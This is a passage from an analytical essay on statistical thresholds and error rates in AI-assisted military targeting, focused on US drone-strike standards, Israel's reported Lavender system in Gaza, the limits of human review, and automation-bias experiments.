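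The cost rule shows what is wrong with that exception. In many places a man is more likely than a woman to be a militant, but p, the probability that a particular person is a militant, already accounts for this. A lower threshold for men makes sense only if killing an innocent man is less bad than killing an innocent woman, or if sparing a male militant is worse than sparing a female one. An official might reply that near certainty about men is rarely possible, so requiring it would prevent too many strikes. Lowering the threshold for that reason would mean setting it by the number of strikes wanted.

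### Testing a phrase

Officials defended "near certainty" as a demanding standard, and a White House spokesman quoted by PBS said the policy gave civilians more protection than the law required. In January 2015 a drone strike killed two al-Qaeda hostages, the American development expert Warren Weinstein and the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto. *Why the U.S. Doesn't Always Know Who It's Killing in Drone Strikes* (Childress and Boghani, 2015) reports that the CIA believed the compound belonged to al-Qaeda but did not know exactly who was inside. Obama called the strike "fully consistent" with the guidelines.

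Obama could have been right. If near certainty means 95%, one strike in 20 can kill non-combatants while everyone follows the rules. If it means 99.9%, such strikes should be extremely rare, and a few would suggest that officials were overconfident. Without a number, neither he nor his critics could test the claim. After another strike under the standard, in Somalia, reportedly caused an unexpected casualty, Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* called the practical meaning of "near certainty" an open question.

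People's confidence needs calibrating just as scores do. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured. The analysis attributed the vast majority to human error, even though the militaries had done legal and policy reviews of every strike. In some cases nobody noticed signs that civilians were present, and in others people mistook civilians for combatants, for example by linking intelligence to the wrong person or seeing hostile intent in ordinary behaviour. Because the analysis covered only strikes that had harmed civilians, it can't show how often confident decisions were wrong. Measuring that would require recording a probability before each strike and comparing it with what investigators later found.

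### When the commander wants a number

Under the cost rule, the costs determine the threshold, which determines the length of the list. If a commander instead asks for k names, the length of the list determines the threshold. The system ranks everyone and supplies the top k, so the threshold is the score of the last person on the list, and nobody has chosen it for its error rate.

If the target class has N members, a list of k names can't contain more than N of them, so its precision can't exceed N ÷ k. With 20,000 members, a list of 30,000 names can be at most 67% correct, even with perfect software. The SKYNET team examined its 500 highest-scoring phones. If Pakistan had only 100 couriers with one phone each, at least 400 of those phones would have belonged to other people.

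A continuing demand for new names uses up the members of the target class. Suppose a group has 10,000 members and recruits nobody, and a commander wants 500 new names every week. A perfect system would have listed every member after 20 weeks, and all 500 names in the twenty-first week would be wrong. A real system's error rate would rise much sooner, because the members it had not yet listed would be the ones who looked most like everyone else.

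Demand can also make a threshold stricter. If 5,000 people pass the cost rule but an air force can strike only 50, it can select the 50 strongest cases. Demand becomes dangerous when the commander wants more names than the evidence supports.

This is easy to miss in a summary figure. Suppose analysts have a list of 20,000 names, 95% of them correct, and a commander asks for 10,000 more, of which 60% are correct. The full list contains 25,000 members among 30,000 names, so its average precision is still 83%. Its marginal precision, the share of members among the names added by the latest change, is 60%. The table also divides the first 20,000 names into two groups, and all its figures are invented.

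| Names added | Members | Non-members | Marginal precision | Average precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 15,000 | 14,700 | 300 | 98% | 98% |
| Next 5,000 | 4,300 | 700 | 86% | 95% |
| Next 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 83% |

The final 10,000 names are a third of the list but contain four-fifths of its errors. Adding them lowers average precision by only 12 percentage points but raises the number of non-members on the list from 1,000 to 5,000.

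The cost rule applies to each added name, so the relevant figure is marginal precision, the share of added names that are correct. With a ten-to-one ratio, the 91% threshold admits the first 15,000 names and excludes the rest, including the next 5,000, even though the list of 20,000 is 95% correct on average. A commander who asks for 30,000 names accepts three members for every two non-members among the last 10,000, and so treats killing an innocent person as at most one and a half times as bad as letting a militant go. Few commanders would defend that ratio aloud, but they can request a list of that length without stating it.

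Even 60% is an average over 10,000 people, and precision is probably lower among those with the lowest scores. An accuracy check on the original 20,000 names would not measure precision among the names added later. To find the marginal precision, someone would have to draw a sample from the new names alone and investigate each person in it before the strikes begin.

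## Lavender: reported changes to threshold and definition in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham that in October 2023, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, intelligence staff checked several hundred names that Lavender had picked out and judged 90% of them correct. They said the army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without looking into the reasons for each name. They also said that the threshold fell when targets ran short and that the definition of "Hamas operative" sometimes widened. Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gives the fullest version of their account. If the officers are right, the 90% figure covers only one version of the list. The Israeli military denies that Lavender worked this way.

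### Every member a target

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army used "human target" to mean a senior operative whom it could kill at home even with civilians around. Before approving one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and phone number, and establish when he was at home. This was manageable for a few dozen men. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, whatever his rank.

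The decision widened the class of people the army would kill at home, but not necessarily the class of lawful targets. The IDF told the Guardian that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and that its legal policy "did not change during the course of the war". One of the six officers, whom Abraham calls A., agreed that killing any Hamas soldier was lawful. Melzer's guidance for the ICRC is narrower, but it also allows an army to attack a junior fighter at home if fighting is his lasting role. However, A. said that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two". Under Melzer's guidance, a man who had given up fighting for good a year earlier would be a civilian.

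The new policy required names that the army did not have. B., a senior officer, said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The commander of Unit 8200 had anticipated this problem in a book he published under a pen name in 2021. He called people a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and proposed a machine that could produce tens of thousands of targets, with humans still deciding whether to attack.

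### Ratings for most of Gaza

According to the officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Engineers trained it on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a separate armed group.

In addition to anonymous testimony, the evidence for this part of the account includes footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 talk by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. The speaker described a tool for finding dangerous people and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He added that people of flesh and blood make the decisions.

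The known operatives were probably a poor sample of the unknown ones. If Israel had mostly followed senior men, its engineers trained the system mostly on senior men and then used it to find junior members, who may have had different contacts and routines. The NSA had the same problem with its seven couriers, though Israel presumably had many more examples. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, spoke of only "a few actually confirmed cases" in an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). He was relying on journalists' reports, which don't give the size of the training set.

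### A lower threshold or a wider definition

B. told Abraham that on days when nobody left on the list had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Commanders were shouting for more targets, he said, and the officers got through the existing ones very quickly. Another officer said he had, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked when targets went home, because the number of attacks had dropped.

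The demand for more targets came from as high as the prime minister. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay accusing Israel of genocide, retells a cabinet exchange published by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. The army's count covers all kinds of targets, including buildings, so it can't confirm that anyone lowered Lavender's threshold, but it makes B.'s description of the pressure believable.

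B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, and three other officers gave the same figure. But the number changed all the time, B. said, because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped Hamas govern but did not really endanger soldiers. The ICRC interprets the law as treating them as civilians unless they also fight.

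B.'s "bar" could mean the threshold or the definition. Police officers in Gaza spoke to Hamas officials as part of their jobs, so many may have scored only a little below fighters, and lowering the threshold would have been enough to include them. If the army instead redefined "operative" to include them, engineers could have made the change by relabelling the training data or altering a filter on the results. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm and adjusted its "search parameters" in the first few weeks, which could describe a change to either the threshold or the definition. In each case, an officer using the system would have seen the same policemen appear on the screen.

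Abraham quotes only B. on the falling threshold, so that claim is less well supported than the figure of 37,000. B. largely defended Lavender, so he is unlikely to have invented a flaw in it, but he may have generalised from a few bad days. His account of the definition has more support. Another officer called the limits of Hamas affiliation "a vague boundary" and asked whether it included a man who helped the organisation without a salary, or one who had left it.

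### Civilians in the training data

An officer who worked with the data science team that trained Lavender gave the most specific evidence of a loose definition. He said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers.

A mislabelled training example affects more people than the one it describes. When a rescue worker is labelled an "operative", the software treats whatever distinguishes his records, such as calls to a dispatcher, as a sign of militancy. Other rescue workers with the same habits then get higher ratings, and so may ambulance drivers or municipal engineers who appear nowhere in the training data. The officer argued that even someone who thought civil defence workers deserved to die should worry, because training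 on civilians' communication patterns would lead the software to pick out more civilians.

A stricter threshold only partly solves the problem. Raising the threshold removes the doubtful cases first if the labels are accurate, but with labels like these, a rescue worker may be among the highest scorers because he closely resembles some of the examples. A stricter threshold would then remove some real but less typical fighters before it removed him.

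The officers also described errors that no definition would prevent. Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

### What the 90% measured

Intelligence staff drew their sample from the people Lavender had selected, so their 90% figure is an estimate of precision. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 names on the list at its peak would be wrong. Sampling error adds some uncertainty. If the sample was 300 names, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from about 86% to 93%, which corresponds to between roughly 2,600 and 5,100 wrong names.

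The larger uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. In one passage Abraham writes that they checked each person's "affiliation with Hamas". In another he writes that the remaining 10% were not members of the military wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed clerks and police officers, so many people were affiliated with it without fighting for it. Suppose, in an invented example, that the staff checked 400 names and found 360 affiliated with Hamas, of whom 80 were police, ministry staff or rescue workers. Lavender would score 90% on affiliation but only 70% on membership of the military wing.

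No one has said what evidence the staff used to check names. If Israel had not tracked junior operatives before the war, it had few independent records to check their names against. Captured documents or an informant could confirm that someone was a junior operative. Staff who looked again at the calls and contacts behind the rating would mostly have repeated the software's analysis, including its mistakes.

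The staff measured the 10% error margin on one list, at one threshold, under whatever definition then applied. A lower threshold or a looser definition changes the margin. Others have since treated it as a permanent property of the software. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian government, lists it among Lavender's features, next to loose definitions of a military target.

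The test also checked names on a list, not the people in the houses. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target gave his phone to his son, an older brother or "just a random man". A check of whether the target belonged to Hamas would count such a case as correct, even though the army might bomb the wrong person.

The way the army located people may have raised the error rate further. B. said that once officers had entered the names, each person became a target as soon as he was at home. Fighters had more reason to stay away from home during the war than a policeman or a fighter's cousin flagged by mistake. Suppose the list held 33,300 members and 3,700 others, and that in a given month 30% of the members and 60% of the others spent time at home. The tracking system would have found 9,990 members and 2,220 others, so 18% of the strikes would have been aimed at men outside the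 target class, even though 90% of the list was correct. The percentages for time at home are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

For the same reason, 3,700 is not an estimate of the number of people killed by mistake. No public source reports how many people on the list the army attacked, and the figure leaves out the families and neighbours who died with them.

### More names than fighters

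Before the war, American and Israeli estimates put the membership of Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000, according to the Guardian. If 90% of the 37,000 names had been correct, as the test suggested, Lavender would have found 33,300 members, more than the whole estimated force. If only Hamas fighters count, at most 68% of the names could have been correct on the lower estimate and 81% on the higher. At least 7,000 to 12,000 names would then have been wrong, two to three times as many as the test suggested.

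Even these limits assume that Lavender found every fighter. The table also shows precision if a fifth of the members were missing from the list.

| People in the target class | Highest possible precision | Precision if 20% were missing |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (lower estimate for Hamas) | 68% | 54% |
| 30,000 (higher estimate for Hamas) | 81% | 65% |
| 33,300 | 90% | 72% |
| 41,600 | 100% | 90% |

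Islamic Jihad may account for part of the gap, because Lavender covered its members and the estimate for Hamas did not. To explain the whole gap, Islamic Jihad would have needed between 3,300 and 8,300 fighters, all of them on the list. If the list missed a fifth of the fighters in both groups, Islamic Jihad would have needed 11,600 to 16,600. The IDF mentions Islamic Jihad's separate manpower in its statement on data technologies but gives no number.

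The estimates for Hamas could also be too low. An army that did not routinely follow junior members would have had trouble counting them, and Hamas may have recruited more after the war began. But Hamas also lost men in the attack of 7 October and in the bombing that followed.

The 90% figure may instead have been accurate for a shorter list. If that list had 20,000 names, it would have contained 18,000 members. At most 12,000 of an estimated 30,000 fighters could then be among the 17,000 names added later, so no more than 71% of the added names could be correct.

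The explanation that best fits the testimony is a target class wider than the military wing, since B. said that a broader definition added names, including those of police and civil defence workers. Several of these explanations may be true together. The figures rule out the simple reading, in which Lavender listed 37,000 Hamas fighters and was wrong about a tenth of them. That reading would also require Lavender to have missed almost no fighters while wrongly flagging only 3,700 of about 2.27 million non-members, a false positive rate of 0.16%. At a similar rate, the NSA's first random forest missed half of its known couriers, although Israel had much richer data on Gaza than the NSA had on Pakistan.

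### The military's reply

The IDF told +972 that its tools only "assist officers in the process of incrimination" and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. It denied that a kill list existed. In a longer reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributed others to a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It also denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and wrote that the Lavender database was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

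In its reply, the IDF also said that commanders weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for each target individually, and do not strike when the harm would be excessive. It said that most of the munitions used were precision-guided and that trained pilots could drop unguided bombs with high precision. It denied that there was "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

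The IDF published a statement on its data technologies in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. The IDF denies media claims that Lavender and Habsora, a tool for suggesting buildings and other objects, select targets autonomously and that the army uses them to strike targets unlawfully, calling both claims completely false. Under a binding Intelligence Directorate procedure, a person can be a target only if they are a member of an organised armed group or a direct participant in hostilities. A human analyst must make that judgment and can't base it only on the person's inclusion in Lavender. The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that staff regularly update and verify, and argues that the tools make analysts better informed and reduce errors.

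Some of the IDF's account is compatible with the officers'. None of the six claimed that Lavender launched strikes by itself, and a list of probable members is not a list of confirmed ones. The dispute is over whether officers treated the people on the list as confirmed members. They said the check on a junior target took about 20 seconds, which would break the procedure the IDF describes.

The IDF's categorical denial that it has a system predicting who is a terrorist conflicts with the officers' account. Its statement does not cover ratings, a threshold, a sample test, the number of people in the database, or whether the working definition of an operative ever differed from the written one. As Elliott noted, the IDF does not appear to deny producing targets on a large scale, and attributes the pace to staff working day and night.

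### The case for relying on the ratings

Some of the officers who described these practices also defended them. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and "the machine did it coldly". Another officer argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior militant, and should save its analysts for senior commanders and accept the software's margin of error. A third said that even when officers did not know whether a particular name was right, they knew that "statistically it's fine".

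B.'s comparison has some merit. Grief and anger can distort judgment, and nobody has published an error rate for the analysts who picked targets by hand, so Lavender may have been more accurate than a hurried human working from the same data. But the software only ranked people. Officers decided how far down the list to go, and according to B., they were under constant pressure from superiors shouting for more targets. The training team decided whom to call an operative. Grief could influence both decisions, even though the resulting list would look impersonal.

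The argument about time is weaker. It would be strong if the men had been about to fire, but they were at home, and the army was short of time because it had decided to attack thousands of them as soon as possible. It could have waited or attacked fewer people. The officer was in effect judging that killing junior militants quickly was worth the mistakes. On the cost rule, a list that is 90% correct passes if killing an innocent man is at most nine times as bad as letting a militant go. For the last names added, the ratio would have to be much lower.

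### Legal assessments

The army's legal case starts from the claim that every fighter in Hamas's military wing is a lawful target. If so, neither the number of targets nor the use of a computer to find them is evidence of illegality. The law does not require certainty, and the army could argue that 90% amounts to the "reasonable certainty" that Israel claimed to apply in 2014. The procedures the IDF describes, if officers followed them, also meet the main requirements for verifying a target and weighing civilian harm.

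Critics mostly attack the practice the officers described. Human Rights Watch found that the Israeli tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked violating the rule that armies must distinguish civilians from military targets. Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, went further, arguing in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that using Lavender leads to systematic violations. Woodcock assumes that everyone above the threshold becomes a target, which the IDF denies, so their conclusion depends on the officers' testimony being accurate.

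Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and examines the duty to verify targets at each stage. These stages help sort the allegations about Lavender. Counting a rescue worker as an operative is an error of legal qualification, which more data would not correct. Flagging a fighter's cousin is an error of classification, which better data or a higher threshold might prevent. Bombing a target's brother who had borrowed his phone is an error of identification. A 90% result on affiliation is mainly evidence about classification.

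The allowance for civilian deaths drew the sharpest criticism. Two officers said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, though the limit later fluctuated and was at one point as low as five. An international law expert at the US State Department told the Guardian they had never "remotely heard" of anyone accepting a ratio of one to 15, especially for low-ranking fighters. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer at the think tank Crisis Group, said that 15 deaths could sometimes be proportionate, but that an army can't set an acceptable number for a whole category of targets. The IDF agrees that strikes can't be approved by category, which its procedures forbid, and denies having done so.

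### Reporting since 2024

The Washington Post's investigation at the end of 2024 supported the claim that Lavender scored people. Earlier that year, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed to an army more interested in speed than accuracy. Its author had previously argued that Habsora (the Gospel) had a more limited role in targeting, and wrote that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. RUSI also cautioned that outsiders can't fully test the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

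The largest body of new testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, reported interviewing 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in previous investigations. The 24 may include some or all of the original six, so the two groups should not be added together and counted as 30 witnesses. The film shows that many more than six people were willing to describe the system, but all of them spoke to the same journalists.

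The IDF categorically rejected the film's allegations the next day, objecting that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or even whether they had served. But two weeks later, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and claimed that the interviewees had all served in the first, with no access to the rest. The military could hardly have known this without identifying them, or at least accepting that they had served. On 1 October it issued a detailed rebuttal. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the military denied letting AI select targets, ignoring the results of strikes, or approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths.

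The point about seven stages is a fair objection to witnesses who claim to know that nobody checked their work later. It is less relevant to testimony about Lavender's threshold, definition and training data, because the officers who produce the names are most likely to know how the army selected those names.

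## Human review as a second test

Armed forces usually answer worries about false positives by saying that a person checks every flag. The IDF says that an analyst must independently verify each target, and the United States has policies requiring human oversight of the use of force. But the reviewer is in effect a second classifier, with a miss rate and a false positive rate that determine how useful the check is.

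### What a check adds

In a hypothetical example, 800 of the 1,000 people on a list are members of the targeted group. A reviewer passes 95% of the members and stops half of the non-members. He approves 760 members and 100 non-members, which raises precision from 80% to about 88%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result. He is 1.9 times as likely to pass a member as a non-member, so the odds that an approved person is a member are 7.6:1, up from 4:1 before review.

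This reviewer removes 100 people who should never have been on the list and lets 40 militants go, so he is worth having even if a commander thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. Still, about one approved name in nine is wrong. To reach 95% precision he would have to stop 80% of the errors, and to reach 99% he would have to stop 96%. If he reviewed the much poorer list from the invented screening system whose flags were 9% correct, precision would rise only to 16%.

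The number of names a reviewer rejects is a poor guide to their skill. If they rejected one in 20 of the 1,000 names at random, they would remove 50 people and precision would stay at 80%. The table compares several kinds of review of the same names.

| Review | Members approved | Non-members approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| One reviewer who stops half the errors | 760 | 100 | 88% |
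| One reviewer who rejects 5% of names at random | 760 | 190 | 80% |
| Two independent reviewers, each stopping half the errors | 722 | 50 | 94% |
| Seven independent reviewers, each stopping half the errors | 559 | 2 | over 99% |

### Errors the reviewer shares with the software

The 50% has to be the reviewer's success rate on the software's mistakes, which are harder than ordinary cases. An analyst who could correctly clear nine out of ten residents picked at random may do far worse on the software's list, because the software has already selected the innocent people whose records look most like a militant's. An analyst who opened the file of Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist, would have found the same travel that raised his score. If the analyst reads the same records as the software and reasons in the same way, he will approve about 95% of both the wrong names and the right ones, and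 precision will stay at 80%.

Some mistakes are easier to catch than others. Suppose that 150 of the 200 wrong names belong to people whose records look suspicious, while the other 50 are mix-ups, such as a man who shares a militant's name. A reviewer with the same records might stop 90% of the mix-ups but only 10% of all the other names. Precision would then rise to 84%, and 135 of the 140 innocent people still on the list would be the suspicious-looking ones. Having caught nearly every mix-up, the reviewer would probably think the check worked well.

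Extra stages of approval have the same limitation. In the table, seven independent reviewers nearly eliminate errors but also miss 30% of the members. If all seven read the same file and make the same judgment, precision stays at 88%. The Israeli official who responded to the film *NAZA* said that targeting has seven stages, but he did not say at how many of them anyone rechecks whether the person is a militant, or with what evidence. The American "baseball card" passed through several offices on its way to the president. Senior officials could weigh the politics and the risk to bystanders, but they could hardly discover from the card that an analyst had attached the wrong name to a phone. In Takhar, a call to a local official could have exposed that mistake.

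### Twenty seconds in Gaza

According to the Israeli officers who spoke to Abraham, the only check on a junior target before the army bombed his house was whether he was a man. The army assumed that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," said B., the senior officer, who did dozens of these checks a day. Officers also examined the expected harm to bystanders, but this did not test whether the target was a militant.

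As a second test, this check can remove only women, because it passes every man whether or not he is a member. Take a list of 1,000 names that is 90% correct, as the army's sample suggested Lavender's was, and suppose that 10 of the 100 people wrongly flagged are women. The check raises precision from 90% to 90.9%. If 50 of the 100 were women, precision would still reach only about 95%, and so high a share of women is unlikely if the known militants used to train the software were all men.

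The check could not catch the error when the system flagged a policeman, a male rescue worker, a fighter's cousin or a man who shared an operative's nickname. It would also miss an error that B. called common, in which a target had handed his phone to another man. If he had handed it to his wife, the check might have saved her, since it would not have approved a woman as a target.

B. explained that it takes little time to tell a male voice from a female one, which implies that officers were listening to the person. The voice was new evidence, because Lavender's rating rested largely on records of contacts and movements. The officers used it only to establish the person's sex, but a few more minutes of listening might have exposed some of the software's mistakes by revealing that the speaker was a teenager or that other people called him by a different name.

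The officers' working hours don't explain such short checks. Three dozen checks of 20 seconds take 12 minutes. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names Lavender marked at its peak would have taken 18,500 hours, or less than three weeks for 100 officers working ten hours a day. The number of officers is hypothetical, and nobody knows what half an hour would have uncovered, but a large army willing to wait could have made longer checks.

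The IDF rejects this account. A footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the 2026 paper on soldiers and algorithmic advice, also calls the reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing The Washington Post, it attributes how the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. The two explanations are compatible, because on B.'s account the 20-second check followed from a level of confidence that commanders had accepted. He said that officers checked more carefully at first, and that the brief check became the protocol once they found that the system was usually right.

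### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking "automation bias". The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is "algorithm aversion". Both errors have led to deaths. In 2003, Patriot missile units whose practice was to rely on the system's automatic settings had two accidents that killed three people, and failures in the automated identification system contributed to both (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* counts this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly and the crew rejected its output.

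Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden image whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people who knew a little and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

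The pattern is plausible, but a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The rate includes both giving in to bad advice and accepting good advice, so the most knowledgeable people may have been more discerning or just more stubborn. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* separates the two kinds of change. Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all these rounds and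 the cadets in 3.9%. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%, after adjusting for skill in practice, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The description made little difference to the public in this comparison.

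The cadets' results are the best evidence that trained reviewers can resist a machine's mistakes, but the paper cannot establish that training caused the difference between cadets and the public. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. Their academy also selects its students, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

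The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that people are more inclined to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45% is probably too high, because the count appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of them, 236 cadets would produce about 519 rounds with advice, close to the 516 the paper counts. A cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

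If that is what happened, the paper also understates how often people gave up a right answer when wrong advice contradicted it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%. If each group did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up about one in ten of these right answers and the public about one in three.

Participants in another pair of experiments deferred to the machine far more often. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes with 135 people at a university and 423 online. Participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random,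 and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

| | University group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on first answer | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. A plain machine that answered in a text box persuaded people almost as often as a humanoid one that talked and gestured. Participants were more willing to change their minds when they had first identified an enemy than when they had first identified civilians, so they kept some reluctance to kill.

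When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random. A human reviewer's agreement with software may also create unwarranted confidence. If an analyst approves a name mainly because the software flagged it, his commander may mistake the approval for an independent opinion.

The participants had understandable reasons to defer to the robot. They rated it as better at the task than they were, many were unsure of their own memory, and nobody told them how they were doing. Deferring to a more capable partner is sensible if the partner is in fact more capable. The experiment models what happens when a system is unreliable and nobody finds out, which is a real danger in targeting because analysts may never learn whether a dead man was a militant. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task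 does not resemble military procedure and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

The cadets differed from Holbrook's participants in training, but they also had better evidence. In the rounds that counted, the cadets had the aircraft on the screen and a guide showing them what to look for, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer reviewing a scored list is often closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, because no guide shows what a militant looks like and much of the file may come from the data that produced the score.

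In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants who had a robot adviser often doubted its grasp of morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None mentioned following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, though their explanations may leave out influences they did not notice. The study also concerned moral advice, and an officer who would never let software decide whether a death is justified may still accept its answer to what looks like a factual question, such as whether a man belongs to Hamas.

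No participant in these experiments was ordered to trust the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues in its conclusion that if procedures require staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, not with a bias in the person at the screen. This fits the Gaza testimony, in which officers said they were to treat Lavender's decision essentially as an order, a rule that would have led a West Point graduate to approve the same men.

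Accurate software can also make human checking worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in the same paper, reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Axelsson had expected operators to stop trusting an intrusion alarm that was usually false. Operators learn to trust an alarm that is usually right, and a reviewer who approves every name on a 90% correct list will be right nine times in ten.

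Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the software's advice, or showing the advice only to those who ask for it. A similar approach reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. It is harder to apply to a list of targets, because everyone on the list has already been flagged by the software. An army would also have to give reviewers files on people the software had not flagged, without saying which were which.

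### Approval at speed in the Iran war

The American war against Iran in 2026 raised these questions on a much larger scale. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, help set priorities and assemble strike plans, according to CNAS (2026). Before the war, an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI targeting software, had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 may have been doing clerical work that software does better, but each of them might also have noticed a mistake.

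Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. That rate is for the whole operation, so if 100 officers shared the work, each would have six minutes per decision. It can't have been a sustained rate of strikes, since at that rate 13,000 targets would have taken only 13 hours. The article treats a remark by Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, as apparent confirmation that his forces reached the goal, but Cooper said only that processes that used to take hours or days now took seconds. Public sources don't show how long anyone spent verifying a target.

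At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, an institute for innovative governance and a university ethics centre. They were outside experts, and none appeared as a serving officer who had approved strikes on Iran. Their warning is therefore an argument about how speed affects review, and the experiments and the Gaza testimony give it some support.

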